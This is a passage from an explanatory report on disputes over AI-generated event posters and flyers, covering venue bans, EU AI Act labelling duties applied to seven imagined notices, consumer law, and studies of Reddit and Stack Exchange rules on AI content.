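On 12 September 2026, Kerr announced a policy for McKinley Park News in Chicago under the heading "We won't share your AI slop event posters". "Slop" is a common insult for careless AI output. The heading mentions only posters, so the site can still list the date and place of those events in its calendar, which Kerr describes as the neighbourhood's canonical list of events.

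The Mean Eyed Cat and the Free Trade Inn in Newcastle similarly refuse to display artwork from the breweries that supply them if they believe it is AI-made, Lake reported for the BBC in *'Breweries using AI could put artists out of work'*.

Westside Library in Galway, by contrast, displayed an AI-made event poster that somebody else had supplied. When Allan Cavanagh, a professional caricaturist, objected on Instagram, the library replied that it had not created the poster. Another commenter wrote that, as they understood it, the library doesn't use AI for its own advertising but won't turn away an event because the organiser did. Cavanagh, who published the exchange in Caricatures Ireland's *Complaint to Westside Library on the use of Generative AI*, argued that a library that knowingly shows an AI-made picture is using AI to promote the event, whoever made the picture.

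The library's position matches the AI Act, which puts the labelling duty on whoever decides to generate the content, not on those who only pass it on. Cavanagh's position is closer to that of the Newcastle pubs. People who hold it will blame whoever runs a noticeboard for what is posted there, so a library can expect complaints even if it has complied with the law.

A public library also has less freedom than a pub to refuse flyers. The American Library Association's *Exhibits, Displays, and Bulletin Boards* recommends written policies that are content neutral, clearly defined and applied equally to everyone. A ban on AI-made flyers might count as content neutral, since it concerns how people made a flyer and could apply to both a church supper and a union meeting. But it would be harder to define the ban clearly and apply it equally if librarians had to judge by eye which flyers were AI-made.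 A library that asked organisers to label AI-made flyers would not have to turn anyone away, but it would be relying on their honesty.

### Complaints about festivals and public bodies

Oakland First Fridays is a street fair that local art galleries started in 2006 and that now draws about 30,000 people a month, by its organisers' count. Its spring 2025 flyer, made with AI, showed people strolling past a building hung with pink flowers. "Shame on you," one Instagram user wrote, accusing the fair of stealing from the artists it owed its existence to. The organisers replied that they were a nonprofit running a free event and could not afford to hire artists, and that they had edited the AI's design considerably. The flyer did not break any house rule. The reporter in NPR's *AI Art Flyer Brings Controversy to Oakland First Fridays* (2025) thought it looked fine, but missed the sense that an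 artist had seen something and wanted to express it.

Around the same time, Fingal County Council, north of Dublin, announced a monthly food market at Swords Castle. The picture showed half a man emerging from a counter and smiling stallholders with an unclear number of fingers. It did not show the castle. Users of Dublin's Reddit forum called it "AI slop". Dublin InQuirer's *To artists’ ire, a council poster shows the hands of AI* reports that the council had hired an approved print designer and could not find out from the designer where the image came from. The council said it had no photographs yet because the market was new, and that it planned to take some once the market opened.

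Wilson (2026) reported in *'They didn't ask permission'* that members of the public in Limerick criticised the council's events team in October 2026 for using AI to promote Christmas. Elected officials also criticised the team because they were worried about creative jobs.

The University of Louisville's biology department backed down faster than any of these. In September 2026 it advertised a volunteering day in a campus garden with a graphic in the style of the video game *Stardew Valley*. Commenters accused it of using AI, and one said that this undid the good of the gardening ten thousand times over. The department soon deleted the post without saying whether it had used AI. A student complained more gently about the history department's picture for a course on modern East Asia, saying they loved the department but asking why it was using AI. Posey, who described both episodes in the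 student newspaper, cited no university rule against such posters. The objection was to the look of AI images and to their harm to artists and the environment.

### Whether anyone would settle for a label

Dublin City Council has come closest to asking for a label. After the Swords Castle picture caused trouble in a neighbouring council area, a spokesperson told the Dublin InQuirer that the city did not use generative AI in its own media and marketing. The spokesperson said the council would work with its suppliers and contractors to ensure that any use was "responsibly applied and correctly referenced". "Referenced" could mean a visible label, but it could also mean a line in an invoice that the public would not see. This was a statement of intent to a newspaper, and the council did not set out any wording for a label.

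In other cases, people have either refused AI-made work or tolerated it without a label. Westside Library tolerated it. Fagan, who dislikes AI menus, would not be much bothered by a chip shop that used AI to post its opening hours, but expects more of a family café that makes everything from scratch. Neither the library nor Fagan asked for a label. None of the cases involves a church, school or club that accepts AI-made flyers as long as they are labelled.

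The organisers of a Christmas market in Belfast banned the sale of AI-generated artwork and products altogether, instead of requiring labels that would let shoppers choose. They also put up a poster with an "AI ban" logo, according to AFP's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025). "We have to take a stand," the co-organiser Jonathan Brennan told AFP. The ban covers goods and not notices, but it follows the same logic as the bans on flyers.

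Some businesses have begun to label their work as made without AI. *Businesses Go Viral for Making Signs Without AI* (Cox, August 2026) collects hand-written signs from bars, a café, a hair stylist and a library. The library's sign, on a piece of cardboard, reads "We will not be using AI to create content." Some posts of these signs have tens of thousands of likes. Nobody checks whether these labels, or "made with AI" labels, are true. Businesses probably adopt the no-AI label unprompted because they benefit from it, whereas "made with AI" mostly invites criticism.

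One comment also suggests that a label would not satisfy everyone. Interaksyon, a Philippine news site, quoted a Reddit user who called a video advertisement misleading even though it was marked as AI, because the burger a customer received looked nothing like the one in the video. This is one commenter's recollection, but the reasoning is sound, because the label disclosed how the advertiser made the video and the customer wanted to know what the food looked like.

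Oakland First Fridays disclosed its use of AI only after people had complained. None of the flyers that started these disputes carried a label, so the cases don't show whether labelling a flyer from the start would lead to a milder reception or just bring complaints sooner.

### The objections

**Lost commissions.** Gabriela Warlet, a musician and designer in Halifax, told Global News that her commissions declined as AI spread. She thinks more musicians have contacted her since Gus' Pub announced its ban. These are one person's impressions, and commissions can decline for other reasons. The Tulsa Flyer reported that Carl Carbonell, a designer in Tulsa, has enough contacts after almost 20 years to find work fairly easily, and worries more about beginners who need small jobs to show what they can do. Gig posters are often jobs of this kind. The street artist Pemex, who now paints murals, told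 CBS News that he started out drawing flyers for bands.

Some people also object to AI flyers, however good they look, because AI companies trained their models on artists' work without asking. Chris Haughton, a picture-book author who chairs an Irish campaign against AI, told Wilson's radio station that he had found one of his pictures 88 times in a training collection of 5.6 billion images.

Some people object to AI-made flyers because they see them as a sign of low effort. Fagan argues that customers notice when a restaurant bakes its own bread, and that an AI-made picture suggests a lack of care. Objectors often prefer something crude because even a bad hand-drawn flyer shows that somebody spent time on it. Posey would rather read the details of an event on loose-leaf paper, and one of the signs Cox found, drawn in pencil with smiling stick figures, similarly reads "I will come to this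 event."

Some people complain that AI-made flyers look alike. Hartnup (2026), in *AI-generated posters don’t have to be horrible*, showed a poster for the Leamington Beer Festival on which a passer-by had written comments. He considered such posters "OK" one at a time and irritating by the twentieth. Tarra Quinn, who makes restaurant videos in Tulsa, told the Tulsa Flyer that the advertisements look so similar that she can't tell which business each one is for. These complaints are about the default look more than about AI. The best-known parody of the genre, headlined "YOUR FLYER LOOKS LIKE GARBAGE", was itself generated with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media.

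**Errors.** Readers sent in examples for 404 Media's *These Are the Worst ChatGPT Flyers You've Sent Us*, including one with the wrong logos for many of the beers it advertised. Cavanagh complained to the Galway library about cups with two handles and an upright piano with features of a grand. Errors like these are the weakest basis for a lasting rule because better models make fewer of them. Agan already noticed that the obvious fakes came from cheaper software.

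**Misleading pictures** do the most direct harm to customers. The Reddit user who started the Philippine discussion had passed a stall covered in AI-made posters and claimed that some of the food on them was not "even remotely close to what they're selling". Zomato, a food delivery app, banned AI-generated images from menus and promotional material in 2024 and offered restaurants discounted photo shoots instead. Tulsa Food Court has covered the outside of its building with AI-enhanced pictures of its dishes. Its owners see no problem with this because they are confident in their food, but Quinn wants to see what she will actually get.

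A label helps only when a picture is misleading and customers take the label as a warning. The demand for bans is therefore less extreme than it looks, because a label doesn't help local artists, and a venue that cares about them has no reason to stop at labelling.

### Why organisers use AI anyway

Organisers mostly say they use AI because they lack money and time. The owners of Tulsa Food Court told the Tulsa Flyer that with AI they can get an advertisement out in 12 hours, while their designers took three to seven days. Organisers cite a lack of design skill less often, but Creative Bloq's *Graphic designers are trying to fix people's terrible AI flyers* suggests that many small businesses see a flyer only as a way to convey information. Businesses that see flyers this way have little reason to learn design.

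James Humphreys, a Fingal county councillor, told the Dublin InQuirer that the Swords Castle picture was better than some of the council's earlier in-house graphics. He assumed that AI had saved a staff member a few hours without replacing anyone.

Several opponents of AI flyers have tried to meet these needs. Carbonell planned a free workshop in Tulsa on making flyers without AI. Posey suggested that student groups offer service hours, which many students need for scholarships, in return for a poster. In Balbriggan, north of Dublin, the illustrator Lauren Fernandes offered to draw posters for small businesses that can't usually afford creative work, taking barter instead of money (Malekmian, 2026, *To counter AI, an illustrator in Balbriggan offers to draw posters*).

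These schemes help organisers, but much of that help comes from artists working for little money. Agan said that the artists on his $50 list normally get ten times as much. Ryan Armstrong, a musician who works at The Diamond, told The Charlotte Focal that designers are often glad to swap artwork for a couple of free tickets (*Plaza Midwood's Diamond Restaurant Bans AI-Made Flyers for Band Bookings*, 2026). The artists agreed to this work, and it may lead to better-paid jobs, but replacing a free AI flyer with a nearly free human one earns them little. An organiser could make a flyer with a marker pen and a sheet of paper for less, without asking an artist to work for a low fee.

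### Judging by eye

Almost everyone who enforces these norms judges flyers by eye, counting fingers, inspecting teeth and looking for mismatched fonts. This works on careless flyers, but it doesn't prove that AI was used. One reader from New Haven, whom friends treat as an AI spotter, told 404 Media that it was hard to back up the verdicts "with vibes".

Even an honest organiser may not know whether an image was made with AI. In September 2026 UK Games Expo, a convention for tabletop games in Birmingham, banned AI-generated text and art from its trade halls. Exhibitors who sell such material risk having their booths closed and losing their fees. Within weeks, artists and visitors spotted AI-made elements in a picture that the convention had posted to promote an exhibitor. The organisers investigated and found that a designer had used a filter without realising that it contained an AI tool.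 "We can not apologise enough for this oversight and mistake," they wrote, and promised to avoid such tools.

Girdwood (2026), in *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post*, pointed out that Photoshop, Canva and Procreate now include AI functions among their ordinary tools, and asked whether small exhibitors would receive the same leniency. Canva's AI functions also complicate the advice of Posey and Carbonell, who both recommend it to organisers as a way to avoid AI. A ban that covers every filter is probably stricter than many of its supporters intend.

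People sometimes wrongly accuse others of using AI. Residents of Lawton, Oklahoma, did so before they noticed the artist's signature on their festival's artwork. Other accusations are never clearly resolved. In 2024 the Haight Ashbury Street Fair in San Francisco chose a poster by Darren Nelson, who works under the name Eyeball James. The owner of an Instagram account that looks for AI art accused him of using AI. Nelson sent a video of some of the picture's layers. The owner then asked for a time-lapse recording of the drawing, and said that Nelson declined to provide more proof.

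The fair's organisers insisted that Nelson had already proved his case. Broke-Ass Stuart's *Has the Haight Ashbury Street Fair fallen to our AI overlords?* (2024) noted a treetop without a trunk and a door on a third floor, but did not conclude whether he had used AI. Nelson had worded his answers carefully and never quite said that he had used no AI at all. He may have used it, or may have been tired of defending himself to strangers. Artists who don't record themselves working have little evidence to offer beyond their own word.

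A venue manager who usually recognises AI-made flyers can still wrongly reject many human-made ones. Suppose a venue receives 100 flyers, 20 of them AI-made, and its manager recognises 90% of the AI-made ones but also suspects 10% of the others. If the manager rejects every suspected flyer, 18 AI-made flyers and 8 human-made ones will be turned away, so nearly a third of the rejections will be unjust. That share would be larger if fewer of the flyers were AI-made. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how accurate venue managers are.

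A venue that receives a flyer as a file could check it for the AI provider's marking, which would be better evidence than a strangely drawn hand. A fair procedure would also let the designer show sketches or layered files privately before anyone made a public accusation.

### Whether people really stay away

Critical public comments are the quickest penalty, and in Louisville they were enough to get a post removed. Refusal is a harsher penalty, because a band may lose a booking or an exhibitor may lose a stall. Organisers probably fear losing customers most. In *Why are all AI posters so bad?*, Reade (2026) told cafés that advertise with AI not to expect a visit, and Posey promised to stay away from campus events that do the same.

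Nobody in these disputes has reported how many people carried out such a threat. Armstrong believes that human-made art brings far more people to a show, but offered no figures. Tulsa Food Court's owners rely heavily on word of mouth and consider AI a small part of their marketing, so a fall in sales would be hard to trace to the pictures. To learn whether AI-made flyers affect attendance, a venue would have to advertise some events with them and similar events with human-made flyers, ideally assigned at random, and compare the turnout.

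The Philippine post drew 4,000 upvotes and Gus' Pub drew thousands of responses, but these numbers don't measure local opinion. Many of those people live nowhere near the businesses, and those who did not mind an AI flyer had little reason to comment.

People may also disapprove of AI-made flyers without saying so. A resident of Altadena, California, told 404 Media that AI-made flyers had multiplied there after the Eaton Fire destroyed much of the town. Eighteen months after the fire, two-thirds of residents were still displaced, and people found it hard to criticise the organisers of events meant to support them.

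## Seven ordinary notices judged by the Act and by community rules

Most of these disputes took place outside the EU or before August 2026, so they don't show how the Act and a community would each treat the same flyer. Seven imaginary notices make the comparison easier. All of them appear in one EU town in December 2026:

- A mother sends 20 families an invitation to her son's birthday party, with a realistic picture of him in a spacesuit.
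- A residents' association puts up a cartoon poster for its winter fair.
- A café window poster shows a photorealistic burger that looks better than the one the café serves.
- A company advertises a Christmas market with a realistic scene of wooden stalls that will not exist.
- A band advertises a gig with a picture of a dragon, and a pub pins it up.
- A dog's owner tapes a lost-dog notice to lamp posts, with a photograph altered by AI.
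- The council publishes a notice, written by a chatbot, about thin ice on the town lake.

The same questions apply to each notice. Who used the AI, and in what capacity? Is the picture realistic, and could it mislead its audience? Does the text inform the public on a matter of public interest, and if so, did a competent person review it? Where would a label go? The answers are inferences from the Act and the Guidelines, since no authority or court appears to have ruled on a similar notice. The community verdicts are guesses based on the reported disputes, nearly all of which were about pictures.

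### The birthday invitation and the lost dog

The mother and the dog's owner are private individuals acting for themselves, so the Act does not require either of them to label their pictures, however realistic the pictures are.

The mother would not need to label even a picture of her son at the controls of a real airliner, just as the family in the European Commission's example does not need to label its Christmas card. The wording of the invitation needs no label either, because the 20 invited families are a closed group and a birthday party is not a matter for public debate. If she organised parties for a living and made the invitation for a client, she would be acting professionally and would have to label a realistic picture that could fool the guests.

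Other families would probably not mind. Stillman's only complaint about her school's bake-sale flyer, an equally minor notice, was that it was bland. Families might well mind if the mother put photographs of their children into an image generator, but a label would not resolve that privacy concern.

The Act requires nothing of the lost-dog notice, even though a misleading picture could do real harm. Suppose the owner's only photograph is dark and shows the dog half hidden behind a sofa. An AI tool brightens it, removes the sofa and fills in the missing half of the dog. Brightening is a minor edit, but the tool has to invent the markings on the hidden half. It might add a white paw that the dog doesn't have, and a neighbour who finds the dog might then ignore it.

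If an animal shelter made this notice in the course of its work, the altered photograph could well be a deep fake and need a label. A careful owner would do more than the Act would require of the shelter. The label "the left side is a guess" is more useful than "AI modified" because it tells searchers which half of the dog to trust. Printing the dark original beside the improved picture would be better still.

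Few people are likely to criticise the owner of a lost dog for using AI to make a notice. None of the reported disputes concerns a notice of this kind.

### The cartoon fair and the status of volunteers

The association's poster shows drawn children with balloons. Nobody would take the picture for a photograph of the fair, so it is not a deep fake. The text gives a date, a place and the price of mulled wine, none of which is a matter of public interest. The poster therefore needs no label, whatever the association's legal status.

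That status starts to matter if a member replaces the cartoon with a realistic picture of a crowded fair. She is unpaid, uses her own ChatGPT account and makes the poster at the committee's request. The Act does not make clear whether anyone then has to label the poster.

There is a good case that the association counts as a deployer under the Act. The Act's definition covers bodies like this one, and the exclusion for personal use applies only to individuals. The European Commission adds in point 19 that an individual is exempt only when acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. Unpaid committee work is non-professional but not obviously personal.

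The Court of Justice has also read a similar exclusion in data protection law narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exclusion for personal activities did not cover a Swedish parish catechist who published details about fellow parishioners on a website. The comparison is limited because the Court based its decision on the website being open to anyone, whereas the Commission accepts that an individual can post a deep fake on social media in a personal capacity.

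The Guidelines also give a reason against a duty. Under point 112, one condition for labelling a deep fake is that deployers use the AI system "for professional purposes". A free fair that neighbours hold once a year brings nobody a regular income and is hardly a business.

An association can thus be neither purely personal nor professional, and neither point mentions associations. Whether it is likely to be a deployer depends on what it does. One that is registered, has a bank account and rents out stalls every year probably is a deployer, because it earns money regularly and because the Act's own wording, unlike the Guidelines, is binding. The duty would then fall on the association and not separately on the member who typed the prompt. A few neighbours without a constitution or a budget have a good argument that they are private individuals. An association that is unsure can put "AI generated"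 on the picture in a few seconds, which is much less work than answering the legal question.

The community would probably judge the harmless cartoon more harshly than the Act does. A local news site with a policy like McKinley Park News's would list the fair but refuse to share the poster. The volunteers could explain that they had no money for an artist, but the organisers of Oakland First Fridays gave that explanation when they were already facing angry comments.

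### The dragon and the pub

The band's dragon poster needs no label, whether the band is a business or a hobby. The European Commission gives dragons as an example of an unrealistic subject, and a gig's date and ticket price are not matters of public debate.

The exclusion covers impossible subjects that have "no potential to mislead", and the deployer has to judge the picture as a whole. If the band placed its dragon above a realistic packed hall with a huge light show, viewers might still think the hall was real. A band that regularly plays for money should then label the picture.

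The pub only pins up the flyer. The Guidelines don't mention pubs among those who merely pass content on, but the same reasoning fits a pub as well as a broadcaster, since the pub had no authority over the band's use of AI. By inference, the pub has no duty under Article 50, even if the flyer contains an unlabelled deep fake. If the flyer has a label, the landlord should avoid covering it with other notices.

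The pub would become a deployer if the landlord asked a chatbot to remake the flyer with a corrected date, because the pub would then be using AI itself. It would have to label the new version if the picture is a deep fake. The pub would probably also be a deployer if it ordered the flyer from a designer and decided that the designer should use AI. Photographing the band's flyer for the pub's Instagram page would not make the pub a deployer, because this only passes the flyer on.

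Organisers who distribute posters to pubs also have to consider whether the label will stay visible there. Point 12 expects deployers in longer chains of production and distribution to take proportionate steps to keep their labels visible, for instance through contract terms. For a one-page poster, it is probably enough to put the label inside the picture, so that trimming the margin doesn't remove it.

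Community rules lead to the opposite result from the Act. The dragon needs no label under the Act, but a venue like the Thomas House would reject it even with one. The pub has no duty under the Act, but some customers would hold it responsible for what it displays, as Cavanagh held the library in Galway responsible.

### The burger and the law on misleading advertising

The café is clearly a deployer. Its picture closely matches one of the European Commission's examples of a deep fake, because it is realistic and makes the burger look better than the real one. The label belongs on the picture. The words "juicy" and "new" are advertising copy and don't need a label.

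Consumer law is the greater risk for the café, and it applies whether or not the café used AI. The main EU rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has put into national law. Under Article 6, a trader's advertisement is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer in another way, including by its overall presentation. The deception must concern something listed in the directive, such as a product's existence or main characteristics, and must be likely to cause people to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

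The Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that the decision to enter a shop can count towards that last condition. A poster that draws people into the café could therefore be misleading even if they then see the real burger and leave without buying anything.

Whether this poster breaks the rules depends on how much, and in what way, the picture differs from the food. The case against the café is strong if the picture shows two patties and the café serves one. It is weak if the lettuce only looks glossier, because the directive allows ordinary exaggeration that people don't take literally, and customers know that advertisers make food look better than it is. The café would be equally liable for the two patties if a photographer had produced the picture without AI.

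Under consumer law, an advert is usually judged by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. The AI Act's deep-fake test also covers passers-by who are easier to fool. The Commission states in a footnote that this test is separate from deception under the directive. So a picture can need a label without being misleading advertising. A cartoon of a double burger would not need a label, but it would be misleading advertising if the café served only singles.

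Point 129 of the Guidelines confirms that labelling the poster does not excuse it. An "AI generated" label does not show how many patties the burger has. The café would therefore have a weak argument that the label changes the overall presentation by leading customers to expect less accuracy. If the advertising misled customers and harmed them, the directive also entitles them to remedies such as compensation or a lower price. The café would be safest using a photograph of the burger it sells.

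The law and the community largely agree on this poster. Customers who received a smaller burger would complain, like those in the Philippine discussion. Some would object to the AI picture even if the burger matched it.

### The market that will not exist

The company behind the Christmas market is a deployer, and its picture of wooden stalls could easily pass for a photograph. The picture needs a label even though the stalls are imaginary, because the European Commission counts anything that could plausibly exist. The lighter rule for creative works is unlikely to apply, because the poster advertises a commercial event and tells people what to expect there.

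Consumer law also applies more clearly here than to the burger, because the poster misrepresents what visitors travel to see. If the company used the same picture to sell pitches to stallholders, a second directive, from 2006, protects the stallholders, as businesses, from misleading advertising.

Something very similar happened at the Kernow Christmas Market in Cornwall, England, in November 2026. The advertisements showed wreaths, banners, lights and Christmas trees. Photographs from the day showed a sparsely decorated warehouse with a handful of traders, according to LADbible's *The Willy Wonka experience has happened all over again* (2026). The headline refers to a notoriously disappointing children's event in Glasgow. High winds had closed a fair meant to run alongside the Cornwall market, so the organisers were not to blame for all of the disappointment.

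The traders had more to lose than the visitors. They had each paid £180 on the promise of 50 stalls and about 2,500 visitors a day. One visitor counted only about five stalls. These figures come from InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a BBC report, *«Все пішло не за планом». В Англії скасували різдвяний ярмарок через ШІ* (2026). David Rowland of Rowlands Attractions, who had made the pictures with AI, said that such images are very easy to make and give people a general idea, and that the real event would never look exactly like the picture. Miraflor (2026), in *Why did the Kernow Christmas Market get canceled?*, reported that the organisers cancelled all the traders' bookings and promised refunds.

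Britain is outside the EU, so the Act did not require a label on advertisements for a market in Cornwall. It almost certainly would have required one in an EU town, but the label would have done little good. A visitor who read "AI generated" would have known that the picture was not a photograph, but could still have expected a large, decorated market, much as people who see an architect's drawing expect the building to match it. The traders relied on promised numbers, which anyone can write without AI.

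Evidence about the event itself was more useful. One commenter on the market's Facebook page had been excited to take the family, but decided against it after seeing photographs from inside. Before opening day, an organiser who wants to be honest could print "illustration only, about five stalls this weekend".

Britain has its own ban on misleading commercial practices, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. None of these reports mentions any action by a consumer authority, and the organisers' promise of refunds may have resolved the most pressing complaint.

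Several content creators posted AI-generated pictures of a nonexistent Christmas market outside Buckingham Palace in London. CTV News' *Tourists baffled by AI Buckingham Palace Christmas market* reports that Brygida, a 25-year-old bank worker, went to see it and found nothing there. If this had happened in Vienna, the Act would have required a label only from creators who regularly earn money from such posts, because they are acting professionally. Hobbyists would not have had to label the same pictures, even though people would have made the same wasted journey.

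A smaller complaint came from within the EU, in Linz, Austria. On 13 November, Linz News' *Realität zu hässlich?* ("Reality too ugly?", 2026) objected that a suspected AI photograph promoting the city's Volksgarten park had nothing to do with reality. If an organisation generated the picture with AI after 2 August, it was probably a deep fake of a real place and needed a label. The local site could only suspect AI, which suggests that it saw no label, but its complaint was that the picture misrepresented the park.

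### The council's notice about thin ice

The Act lists public authorities among deployers, and a notice about ice on a lake informs the public about safety. If the council publishes the chatbot's text without proper review, it must put a label near the headline or at the top.

Proper review would remove that duty. One of the European Commission's examples of exempt text is a public safety warning that a public official approves before it is published and for which the civil protection agency is responsible. But a signature alone is not enough. If the chatbot has stated how thick the ice must be to hold a person, someone who knows about ice has to confirm the figure and the rescue advice.

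Suppose the fire service approves the German text, and the council then has an AI system translate it into Turkish and simplify it for children. Both versions are new AI output, and the exception covers them only if a person reviews them too. The Commission accepts AI translation only where a person has reviewed the translation itself. This is sensible, since a translation error about where the ice is safe could kill someone.

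According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a council that signs the Code has to adopt a review policy, identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how it makes sure the review is adequate, as does every other signatory except established media. A council that has not signed would still be wise to record who checked the notice and when, because it may have to prove that the exception applies. The Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

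If the council adds a realistic AI image of a child falling through the ice, it has to label the image even if the fire service has approved every word.

Residents would probably accept a well-checked text without asking who drafted it. The reported complaints about councils' use of AI concern pictures and video. Limerick council's events team closed the comments under its AI-made Christmas video after a backlash (Gilbart, 2026, *'Limerick version of The Polar Express'*). A mistake about the ice would cause far more anger than the use of a chatbot, and a label would hardly reduce that anger.

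### Laws that draw the line elsewhere

Other jurisdictions have different rules. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, depend mainly on whether AI made the content and much less on whether it could mislead. Companies that offer AI generators must add hidden labels to files and, for many kinds of output, visible ones. People who post AI-made content online must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels. The band would have to declare that its dragon was AI-made when it posted the poster online. New York's law on synthetic performers, signed in December 2025, is much narrower. It requires a conspicuous disclosure if an advertisement's producer knows that it contains an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not a recognisable real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The burger and the dragon would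 need no disclosure under this law, and the market scene would need one only if its shoppers counted as performers.

### Deception and the way a thing was made

The Act seems to be about deception, while community norms are also about how something was made. The cartoon and the dragon couldn't mislead anybody and don't need a label under the Act, but they are the two notices that communities would be most likely to refuse. The European Commission describes the purpose of Article 50 largely in terms of deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud, and does not mention lost commissions or lazy design.

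Artists in Scarborough, England, objected in July 2026 when North Yorkshire Council used AI-generated images in the artwork for a trail of giant deckchairs, as Eichler (2026) reported in *AI row erupts over Scarborough's 400th birthday deckchairs*. A decorated deckchair makes no factual claim, so deception can hardly explain the objection.

However, the Act is less purely about deception than this suggests. A deep fake has to be AI-made, so an equally false picture that somebody assembled by hand from old photographs needs no label under Article 50. The Digital Services Act draws no such distinction. The marking duty applies whether or not the output is deceptive, so ChatGPT's provider has to mark the dragon as well as the burger. The labelling duty for text doesn't depend on whether anyone could be misled either, so an accurate notice about the ice needs a label if a chatbot wrote it and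 nobody competent reviewed it.

Communities care about deception too. The first people to comment on the Kernow market said it looked nothing like its pictures. The law firm Lewis Silkin writes that when shoppers noticed unlabelled AI product photographs on the website of J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, many objected more to the lack of disclosure than to the AI. This is the firm's summary of public opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests that a label would satisfy some critics of a large retailer, even if it would not satisfy a punk pub.

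The Act's rules and the critics' demands differ more clearly in content than in purpose. The café can comply with Article 50 by adding two words to its burger picture, but many of its critics would want it to photograph the burger or hire somebody to make the picture.

| Notice | Label required by the Act? | Where a label would go | Likely community verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday invitation | No: personal use | Not needed | Little objection |
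| Cartoon fair poster | No: not realistic | Not needed | Grumbling; some sites refuse to share it |
| Café burger | Yes; may also be misleading advertising | On the burger picture | Complaints about the food and the AI |
| Imaginary market stalls | Yes; probably misleading advertising too | On the scene | Anger, demands for refunds |
| Band's dragon | No: impossible subject; the pub has no duty either | Not needed | Some venues ban it; the pub may share the blame |
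| Lost dog | No: personal use | On the photograph, if the owner chooses | Sympathy |
| Thin-ice notice | Only without competent review and editorial responsibility | Near the headline | Tolerance if correct, anger if wrong |

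## What is observed when online communities and platforms ask for labels

Nobody counts the flyers put up around a town, so the evidence on disputes over printed posters is mostly anecdotal. Online communities are better documented because their rules are public and researchers can go back through years of posts to count how often people disclosed AI use and how often others accused them of it.

### Art communities on Reddit to the end of 2023

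Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set most of the rules. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) studied 57 visual art subreddits from the founding of each to the end of 2023. Of these, 24 banned AI-made images and 33 had no rule about them.

The researchers looked for posts whose authors said or implied that AI had made the picture, and posts where a commenter said so. They searched posts and comments for 68 keywords, such as the names of image generators, and had a language model sort the matches. When they checked samples by hand, the model had sorted between 82% and 93% of the texts correctly.

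Posts whose authors disclosed AI use or whose commenters alleged it made up 0.49% of all image posts across 2022 and 2023. Over the whole period, authors disclosed AI use on 5,998 posts and commenters alleged it on 4,375, with an overlap of 576. The true share of AI-made pictures could be much higher than 0.49%, because that figure leaves out those that nobody admitted or suspected. It could also be lower, because some of the accusations were surely wrong.

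Self-labelled posts peaked in August 2022, when the image model Stable Diffusion came out, and then declined. Accusations of AI use started rising at about that time and stayed fairly high for longer. In 87% of cases where a commenter alleged AI use, the author had not disclosed any. People may have lost interest in posting AI pictures once the novelty wore off, or kept posting them but stopped labelling them. Matatov and colleagues think growing reluctance to admit AI use could be an important reason for the decline. They can't confirm this from their data because they don't know which unlabelled pictures were made with AI.

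These trends were much the same in communities with and without explicit rules, but members' reactions differed more. Where AI was banned, about 40% of accusations came within an hour of the first comment on a post, compared with under 30% elsewhere. In early 2023, 39% of accusing comments were negative in tone in communities with bans, compared with 28% in those without a rule. By the end of the year, the figures were 42% and 51%. Perhaps moderators with a rule to apply dealt with AI posts before members became angry, while members of the other communities had to argue about the posts among themselves. However, some of the bans probably began partway through the period, which makes the comparison less reliable.

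Rules also seem to have affected who stayed. Newcomers made a quarter of the self-labelled AI posts in communities with bans, but 7% of image posts in general. In communities with bans, 8.6% of newcomers whose first post was a self-labelled AI picture posted again a month or more later, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers whose first post was a picture. In communities without a rule, the figures were 17.8% and 18.7%.

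The people who labelled their pictures chose to do so and may have differed from those who did not, so records like these cannot establish that an honest label does no harm to the person posting where AI is allowed. The records show who complied and who made accusations, but not what the same viewers would have thought of the same picture without its label.

### Most rules are bans

Nobody seems to have repeated this count since 2023, but Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) measured how subreddit rules changed. For *AI Rules?*, they collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among the 227,737 subreddits that appeared both times, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, which was still only 1.2% of them. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

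They also classified 4,458 separate AI rules from the later collection, again with a language model whose results they compared with their own. A rule can fall under more than one heading:

| Type of rule | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | 55% | No AI-generated content of any kind |
| Qualified ban | 24% | No AI fan art unless a human has substantially edited it |
| Permission, often with conditions | 19% | AI recipes are fine if you make the salsa and post a real photo |
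| Disclosure | 18% | Say in the title that AI made the picture, and name the service |
| AI required | 1% | Only AI-generated images |

Outright bans alone therefore outnumber disclosure rules by about three to one. The stated reasons help to explain this. Low quality appears in 13% of the rules, inauthenticity in 12% and low effort in 11%, while only 2% mention misleading content. As at the music venues, a label would not meet most of these objections. However, at least four in ten of the rules give none of the reasons the researchers looked for.

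Subreddits about a particular place, the closest thing on Reddit to a neighbourhood noticeboard, seldom have rules about AI. They made up 1.1% of the subreddits with an AI rule and 4.2% of those with only other rules. Their members may still object to AI-made flyers. Lloyd and colleagues point out that communities usually write a rule after an incident, so a group whose members already agree may never need one.

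The effects of bans are easier to study than those of labelling rules because several similar communities adopted bans at about the same time. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 18 communities banned AI-written answers in the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared changes in these communities with changes over the same weeks in similar communities without a ban. After a ban, people asked 13% more questions, but the share of questions that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

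The comparison removes any trend that affected all the communities alike, so it is stronger evidence about causes than a before-and-after count. But it concerns written answers to questions, and a ban on AI posters would not necessarily bring in more posters. There appears to be no study of this kind on a rule that allows AI-made work if people label it.

### Enforcing a rule without a reliable test

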